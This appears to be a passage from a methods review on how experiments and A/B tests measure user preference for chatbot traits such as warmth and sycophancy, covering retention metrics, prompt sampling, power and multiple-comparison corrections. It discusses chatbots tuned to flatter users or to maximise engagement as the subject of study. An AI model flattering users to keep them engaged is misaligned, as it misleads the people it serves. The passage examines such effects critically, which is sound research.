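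The researchers tested three reward models. The first was trained to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would not ask for a replacement reply, and the third whether both would happen. They randomly assigned new users to the chatbot with one of these models or with none, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows each group's percentage change compared with the group without a reward model.

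| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Requests for a replacement reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a replacement | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Retention here means the share of users who were active on the 30th day after their first conversation. The margins of error were about 4.5 percentage points. Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, so a company that chose among them by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention.

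These are large effects on real behaviour, but they don't show which trait caused them. The selected replies may have been funnier, more coherent, more flattering or more sexual. Speed matters too. In a separate test, Irvine and colleagues found that a one-second delay in replies shortened conversations by about 3%, and a two-second delay by about 6%. If an update makes a model friendlier but slower, an A/B test measures both effects together.

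### Why people come back

People may return to a chatbot because they like its answers, but also because they have a subscription, have past conversations there, or open the app out of habit. Random assignment balances habits formed before the test, so they don't bias the comparison. But they make the effect harder to detect, because people who would return to any version add noise and no information about the difference.

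A new version can also cause users to return more often by creating a habit, though some of them might say they would rather use it less. Users who do not return did not necessarily dislike the answers. They may have solved their problem, or may be using the same company's model through another app.

Many people use several chatbots, but the A/B test records only what they do on one. If a flattering update brings someone back for personal advice while they take their work questions to a rival, the company may still count them as retained. To detect the loss of the work questions, it would need to know what people used each product for.

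Retention can rise when other measures of use fall or stay the same. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a newly trained model against the one already in service, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share who returned at least once within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.0 to 4.2). But sessions became 19% shorter, and total active minutes did not change. If shorter sessions mean people got what they wanted sooner, the model improved in a way that minutes of use don't measure.

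*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper by Chai's developers on their chatbots, also acknowledges that retention may not match what developers really care about. It adds the share of users active at a given moment, but this too measures use rather than satisfaction.

Some measures of use lose the benefit of random assignment. Meta's "engagement depth", for example, averages use only over people who used the chatbot during the test. Suppose 40 people in the control group send 10 messages each. In the test group, 40 similar people do the same, but the new model also attracts 10 casual users who send 2 messages each. Engagement depth is then 10 messages in the control group and 8.4 in the test group, although the new model led nobody to send fewer. Dividing total use by the number of people assigned to each group avoids this problem.

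### A live test of a warmer persona

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest live test of a chatbot's tone. In December 2025, the platform Agnes AI randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two chatbot personas for 18 days. One system prompt made the chatbot warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other made it concise, neutral and focused on the task. Both personas used the same underlying model and features.

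Users of the warm persona had 8.1% more sessions, exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages and created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports. A new session began whenever a user returned after at least 30 minutes away.

The warm persona increased repeat sessions by about 20%, compared with 8.1% for all sessions. The 8.1% figure includes every user's first session, which the persona could not have caused because the user wrote the opening message before seeing any reply. In an ordinary linear regression, the warm persona added 0.134 sessions per user. Users of the neutral persona averaged about 1.65 sessions, or 0.65 after the first, and the 20% is the increase relative to that 0.65.

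The 8.1% estimate is also less certain than it appears. It comes from a Poisson regression, a model for counts that assumes their variance equals their mean unless researchers adjust the standard errors. The variance in the number of sessions was nearly five times the mean, and the standard errors published for closely related regressions appear to be unadjusted. The linear regression doesn't make this assumption, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.25 extra sessions, or 1% to 15% of the neutral group's total. Some effect is likely, but the smaller estimates for particular kinds of user need more caution.

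Those estimates suggest that tone matters more in some conversations than in others. In the first session, the warm persona had no significant effect on people who opened with a task, but people who opened with social chat or a request for knowledge exchanged about 16% more rounds. The number of later sessions that opened with social chat rose by 49.4%, compared with 12.2% for those that opened with a task.

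Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single composite persona. The two prompts differed in identity, tone, vocabulary, interaction strategy and approach to conflict. A chatbot that asks more questions, for example, may get more replies whether or not people enjoy its warmth. The researchers also had no group with an ordinary prompt, so they can't tell whether the warm persona attracted users or the neutral one put them off.

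### Effects that fade or grow

Some of a new version's appeal may be a novelty effect, which fades with use, as it did in the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. Existing users may also dislike an unfamiliar version at first and like it more later. Testing only new users avoids comparisons with an old version, but new users may still find a warm chatbot exciting only at first. Meta's main tests lasted seven days, which is too short to rule out a novelty effect.

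On Agnes AI, the warm persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six. But its effect on the total time users spent in sessions faded from 9.3% to 6.4% and then to 2.6%, and the last figure was significantly smaller than the first. The analysis counted people who had stopped using the service as having zero sessions, so departures did not make the groups less comparable. The evidence that the effect on the number of sessions grew is weak, because the later effects differed from the first only at the 10% significance level, and the first period probably contained most users' first sessions, which would have made its percentage smaller.

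Chai's advantage in retention increased over the 30 days. A percentage advantage like this can also grow while the chatbot's appeal stays the same, because the effects of a constant daily difference accumulate. Suppose one chatbot keeps 95% of its remaining users each day and another keeps 95.5%. After one day, the second has kept about 0.5% more users than the first. After 30 days, it has kept 25.1% of its users and the first has kept 21.5%, an advantage of 17%.

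Trials that ask people to use a chatbot every day, like that four-week trial, can't easily measure whether people would return by choice. The same is true of a 28-day trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which randomly assigned people to an engaging voice, a more distant and professional voice, or text, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

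### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update describe the A/B test results only in words, without giving the number of participants, the length of the tests or the size of any change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the users' preference was large or whether it could have been due to chance.

Meta reported that seven of the eight models it tested after its public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. It also reported that depth fell by 2.9% with one version. But it published only relative changes, so an 8.8% increase in breadth could mean going from 10% of days to 10.9% or from 50% to 54.4%. Chai also reported only relative changes in retention. It did release its models and the anonymised conversations, but its paper still contains unfinished passages with an "X" where a result should be.

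Li and colleagues' test is easier to examine because they published the prompts and the average use per person, and the model can be downloaded. Other researchers could give the same personas to new users. An independent repetition would be especially useful because one of the five authors works for the company behind Agnes AI, which also wrote the prompts.

Companies could make claims about return rates much easier to check without releasing any conversations. They would need to publish how many users they assigned to each version and how many of those users returned each day, and describe everything that differed between the versions.

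## How many people, prompts and models an estimate needs

The live test on Agnes AI involved 9,586 people but only one warm prompt, one neutral prompt and one underlying model. Many chatbot experiments likewise have hundreds or thousands of participants but only one model, one wording of the trait and a few topics. Adding participants shows more precisely how people respond to that wording on that model, but not how they would respond to another warm prompt, which might produce more jokes and fewer compliments.

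### Treating prompts as a sample

Researchers usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, and the standard error shows how much the result would vary with other participants. They could treat their stimuli, the materials participants respond to, the same way. In a chatbot experiment, the stimuli include the system prompts, models, topics and any prewritten replies. The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this issue in 1973 about language experiments in which researchers tested a small set of words and drew conclusions about words in general.

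Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same habit in their own field. A study of racial attitudes, for example, may show participants a sample of the many possible photographs of Black and white people, but researchers seldom account for that sampling in the analysis. The blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) describes standard analyses as treating participants as a random factor (a sample from a larger set) and stimuli as a fixed factor (the only ones of interest). Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2022) extends the criticism to tasks and research sites and argues that ignoring this variation can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

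Treating stimuli as fixed is justified when the conclusion is only about those stimuli, as when a company is deciding whether to ship a particular prompt. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* can compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o without assuming anything about other models. But a researcher who concludes that people like sycophancy is making a claim about prompts, topics and models that the experiment didn't include.

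Researchers rarely choose their stimuli at random. Cheng and colleagues chose their four disputes to represent common kinds of conflict (extended family, shared homes, caring for children and social expectations), and only from disputes in which GPT-4o had contradicted the forum's verdict. Even a perfect analysis would therefore apply only to disputes of that kind.

### The variance of an estimated effect

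Suppose a researcher writes several prompts that produce the trait, runs them on several models and gives each participant one combination. The variance of the estimated average effect, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately:

variance = s_P²/P + s_M²/M + 4s²/N

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is the number of prompts, and s_P is the standard deviation of the trait's true effect from one prompt to another.
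- M is the number of models, and s_M is the standard deviation of the true effect from one model to another.
- N is the total number of participants, and s is the residual standard deviation, meaning how much ratings differ among people who used the same prompt and model.

The 4 appears because each group has N/2 people. Each group's mean has a variance of s²/(N/2), and adding the two gives 4s²/N.

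The formula depends on several assumptions. Half the participants get the trait and half get the comparison, with people spread evenly over the prompts and models. Each person gives one rating, and ratings are equally variable in both groups. The prompts and models are independent random draws from the populations that the researcher wants to describe. A prompt that works better than average on one model works better by the same amount on the others. If that amount varies between models, the formula needs another term for the combinations of prompt and model. Researchers can build a term for topics in the same way.

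Suppose a study uses 2,000 people, four prompts and a single model, and limits its conclusion to that model, so the middle term drops out. If ratings have a residual standard deviation of 1 and the effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.2²/4 + 4/2,000, or 0.012, and the standard error is about 0.11. A researcher who ignored the variation between prompts would report a standard error of √(4/2,000), or 0.045.

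That mistake makes false positives more likely. If the trait had no average effect across all possible prompts, the usual test should give a significant result 5% of the time. With a reported standard error of 0.045 and a real one of 0.11, it would do so about 42% of the time. Repeating the study with new participants and the same four prompts would tend to confirm the false result, because the trait really does have an effect on those prompts.

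| People | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.110 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.105 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.100 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.077 |

Doubling the number of people reduces the standard error by about 4%, while doubling the number of prompts reduces it by about 24%. An experiment with half as many people and five times as many prompts is more precise than any experiment with four prompts. In a small experiment, adding people can help more than adding prompts. With these figures, people and prompts contribute equally to the error at 100 people per prompt. Below that ratio it is better to add people, and above it to add prompts.

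Prompts cost much less than participants, so a researcher could give each person in the trait group a differently worded prompt. That would reduce the standard error in the example to about 0.045. But a thousand paraphrases of one instruction would probably share its quirks, so they would not be independent draws. Several people writing prompts separately, from the same definition of the trait, would produce a better sample.

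### When there are only a few prompts or models

The figure of 0.2 in the example is invented. A researcher has to estimate the variation between prompts from the experiment, and four prompts allow only a rough estimate. If each prompt has its own comparison group, the simplest method is to calculate the effect for each prompt and treat the four results as data points. The 95% confidence interval then extends 3.18 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, to allow for the rough estimate. In the example, that is about 0.35 either way.

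With two prompts or two models, the multiplier is 12.7, so the interval is usually too wide to be useful. With only one, the researcher can't estimate the variation, so the missing term is unknown rather than zero. A study with two models can therefore reasonably report the result for each, but it can't put a meaningful margin of error on the effect for models in general. A population of models is also hard to define, because many models share training data and methods, and researchers can't yet sample next year's models.

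In the first written experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised the likelihood of return by 0.54 points, averaged over both tones, with an ordinary standard error of about 0.15. If the effect varied between disputes by 0.4 points (about 0.2 standard deviations on this scale), the standard error would be 0.25. With the larger multiplier, the 95% interval would then run from about −0.2 to 1.3.

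The live experiment avoids this problem because participants discussed their own conflicts. Each new person brought a new conflict, so the variation between ratings already includes the variation between conflicts. The ordinary interval of 0.33 to 0.88 therefore applies to other conflicts of the same kinds, but not to other wordings of the two system prompts or to models other than GPT-4o.

### Clustered errors and crossed random effects

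If the ratings from one person have a correlation of r with each other, k ratings from that person are worth about this many ratings from different people:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

When a person uses the same version of the chatbot throughout, their ratings are correlated and so carry less information than the same number of ratings from different people. Naveed and Fain analysed 597 discussions of three topics by 200 people. If the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.5, each person's three ratings would carry as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and the study would have about as much information as 300 people giving one rating each. They allowed for the correlation by clustering the standard errors by participant.

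Clustering by participant doesn't account for the choice of topics. Naveed and Fain adjusted for topic, which removes differences in how highly people rate conversations about, say, plastics compared with other topics. But the effect of sycophancy may also be larger for some topics than others. Their intervals therefore describe how much the results would vary if other people discussed the same three topics with the same four versions of the chatbot.

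A mixed-effects model can allow for both people and topics:

rating = b₀ + b₁T + u_person + w_topic + (v_topic × T) + error

T is 1 if the chatbot has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and b₁ is the trait's average effect. The term u_person is how generously a person rates, and w_topic is how highly people rate conversations on a topic. The last random term, v_topic, is how much the trait's effect on that topic differs from the average. Including w_topic but leaving out v_topic still makes the interval for b₁ too narrow, because only v_topic lets the effect vary by topic.

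Statisticians call these random effects crossed if each person discusses several topics and several people discuss each topic. They are nested if each person has their own topics, as in the live experiment on personal conflicts. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe designs of both kinds and give a suitable model for each. According to the tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, the real advantage of mixed-effects models over simpler tests is that they let researchers extend a result to new stimuli as well as new people. However, these models can't make up for a shortage of stimuli. Three topics are too few to estimate v_topic well, however many people discuss them.

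### Choosing the sample size

Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the true effect has a given size. With two equal groups and no variation between prompts, rearranging the earlier formula for the minimum detectable effect gives the number of people needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level:

N = 4s² × (2.8/effect)²

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 784 people, and an effect of 0.1 requires 3,136. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

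Cheng and colleagues aimed to recruit 800 people for their live experiment so that they could detect an effect of at least 0.1 standard deviations. But 800 people give about 80% power for an effect of 0.2 and only 29% for 0.1. The researchers may have meant an effect of 0.1 in Cohen's f, which is half the difference in standard deviations when there are two equal groups. Any mistake here doesn't weaken their main results, since the effect on the likelihood of return was about 0.3 standard deviations, but the study could easily have missed effects as small as 0.1.

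Variation between prompts limits a study's power no matter how many people take part. If the effect varies by 0.2 between prompts, detecting an average effect of 0.1 takes at least 32 prompts, even with unlimited people. With 64 prompts, it takes about 6,150 people. A study of one or two prompts can have excellent power to detect the trait's effect on those prompts but almost none to detect a small effect of the trait in general.

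### Testing several outcomes

Comparing each pair among four versions of a chatbot takes six tests per outcome. If the versions didn't differ and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Researchers correct for this in two main ways.

The Holm method limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. With six tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Cheng and colleagues used, allows a small share of the significant results to be false positives, so it is less strict, as these invented p-values show.

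| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.014 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0417 | No |
| 0.400 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Without a correction, five of the six results would count as significant. The Holm method suits studies where a decision depends on one comparison and a single false positive would be harmful. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is better for screening many traits before a follow-up experiment, since a few false positives do little harm at that stage.

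Naveed and Fain used both corrections. For each outcome, they applied the Holm method to the six comparisons between versions. They applied a false-discovery-rate correction to the overall tests of whether the four versions differed at all. The two can lead to different conclusions. People who used the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the unmodified one, with a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.0065. But the overall test for loss of confidence had a corrected p-value of 0.056, just short of significance, so the difference is less certain than it would seem from the Holm-corrected p-value alone.

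Studies often report p-values corrected for multiple comparisons beside uncorrected confidence intervals, as Naveed and Fain's study does. In that study, the hard-sycophantic version led the objective one on satisfaction, with a published 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.81 points. To have 95% confidence in all six intervals at once, a researcher could use a multiplier of about 2.64 instead of 1.96. This would widen the satisfaction interval to about 0.12 to 0.92, which is still above zero but leaves the size of the lead less certain.

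### Deciding the analysis in advance

A correction works only if it covers every test the researchers ran. If they try six outcomes and report only the two that worked, they still need to correct for all six. Preregistration addresses selective reporting with a dated public record of the hypothesis, main outcome, sample size, rules for excluding people and planned analysis.

A result that researchers predicted in advance is also usually stronger evidence than a pattern they noticed later. For the three-way choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the researchers preregistered one primary prediction, that people would choose the sycophantic AI more often than chance. They listed the full rankings, order effects and people's reasons as exploratory. The 54.6% share who chose the sycophantic AI is therefore stronger evidence than any single difference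 in the reasons people gave.

Chatbot researchers should preregister their prompts and topics too. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses the choice of stimuli as one of the flexible decisions that can produce false positives, along with exclusions and when to stop collecting data. Suppose a researcher writes 20 sycophantic prompts whose true effects average zero and vary by 0.2 standard deviations. If a pilot study correctly identifies the four that users like best, their average effect will be about 0.27 standard deviations. The researcher could then follow the preregistered plan exactly in the main experiment and conclude that users like sycophancy, even though the results only show that they like those four prompts. Drawing the four at random from the 20, or using all 20, would avoid this.

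A preregistered study can still make an unfair comparison or use a narrow sample. Researchers can also add useful checks after preregistering if they label them as additions. Cheng and colleagues, for example, repeated their preregistered regressions with a model that doesn't assume equal steps between the points on a seven-point scale, and reached the same conclusions.

### Reporting how much users differ

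An average effect of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that everyone likes the trait slightly. It could also mean that individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, in which case 34% of users would like the chatbot less with the trait. A developer might ship the trait to everyone in the first case and make it optional in the second.

A between-subjects experiment with one rating per person can't distinguish these cases. It can compare the effect between groups of users, but that comparison is an interaction, like the one between sycophancy and tone, so it needs many more people. Cheng and colleagues report that no participant characteristic significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on any of the preference outcomes. But if the live experiment's sample were split into equal halves, such as younger and older people, the difference between the halves in the effect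 on return would have a standard error of about 0.28 points. The difference would have to be about 0.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the average effect was only 0.61. The effect may therefore have varied substantially between kinds of people without the study detecting it.

To measure differences between individuals, researchers need to give each person both versions several times in random order. Even then, counting the people who gave the trait lower ratings can give the wrong share, because each person's ratings are noisy. In the example above, if each person rated five answers with the trait and five without it, and their ratings of similar answers had a standard deviation of 1, 40% of people would give the trait a lower average, although only 34% like it less. A mixed-effects model with a random slope for the trait separates the real variation from the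 noise. The slope gives each person their own trait effect, just as the steering trial's model gave each person their own trend over time.

A useful report would give the average effect with its interval, the estimated standard deviation of the effect across users, and the rough share of users for whom the effect is negative. It should do the same for prompts. If the average effect is 0.2 and its standard deviation across prompts is also 0.2, about 95% of prompts would have effects between −0.2 and 0.6, so a developer writing a new prompt couldn't be confident that users would like the trait.

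### Where each estimate applies

A study's results also may not apply to people unlike its participants, and recruiting more people from the same source doesn't change that. All 200 people in Naveed and Fain's opinion study lived in the United States, and half used chatbots every day. People who rarely use chatbots, perhaps because they dislike how chatbots talk, might respond differently. Cheng and colleagues note that their participants were also in the United States and that preferences for human-like AI differ between cultures.

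The main experiments differ in all these respects. The last column of the table gives the widest group and setting to which each experiment's results can be generalized without further assumptions.

| Experiment | What the researchers randomised | People | Models and topics | Preference outcome | Where the estimate applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-X | Positions of four models that each person used | 530 | Four versions of one Llama model; users' own topics | Choices, rankings, ratings, stated prices | People like PRISM's returning participants, using these four versions |
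| Cheng and colleagues, written advice | Person | 1,605 in two experiments | Replies from GPT-4o; four disputes | Ratings of quality, trust and likely return | English-speaking US adults reading these replies |
| Cheng and colleagues, live advice | Person | 800 | GPT-4o; one real conflict per person | Same ratings | US adults with similar conflicts, using these two prompts |
| Rathje and colleagues | Person | 3,285 in three experiments | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini; political topics | Enjoyment and choice of chatbot | Short political discussions with these chatbots |
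| Naveed and Fain, opinion study | Person | 200 | GPT-5.4-mini; three policy proposals | Ratings of satisfaction, respect and trust | US adults on Prolific, discussing these proposals with these four versions |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Chatbot for each decision | 1,510 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2; 30 tasks | Ratings and choice of chatbot, with some choices carried out | Similar decision tasks, with these models and prompts |
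| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial | Person | 1,996 | One steered Llama model; wellbeing or UK policy | Daily ratings | UK adults paid for daily use, with this steering vector |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, three-week trial | Person | 1,364 | GPT-4o; set personal topics | Weekly inclination to seek advice from the chatbot or from people | US adults discussing these topics with these versions |
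| Same paper, three-way choice | Labels of three AIs that each person used | 500 | Three styles; one personal problem per person | Choice after three messages with each | US adults on Prolific, after a brief trial of these styles |
| Irvine and colleagues | Person | At least 10,000 per group | GPT-J with different reward models; users' own topics | Conversation length and retention over 30 days | New users of Chai's app |
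| Li and colleagues | Person | 9,586 | One model and two personas; users' own topics | Sessions and messages over 18 days | New users of Agnes AI, with these two personas |
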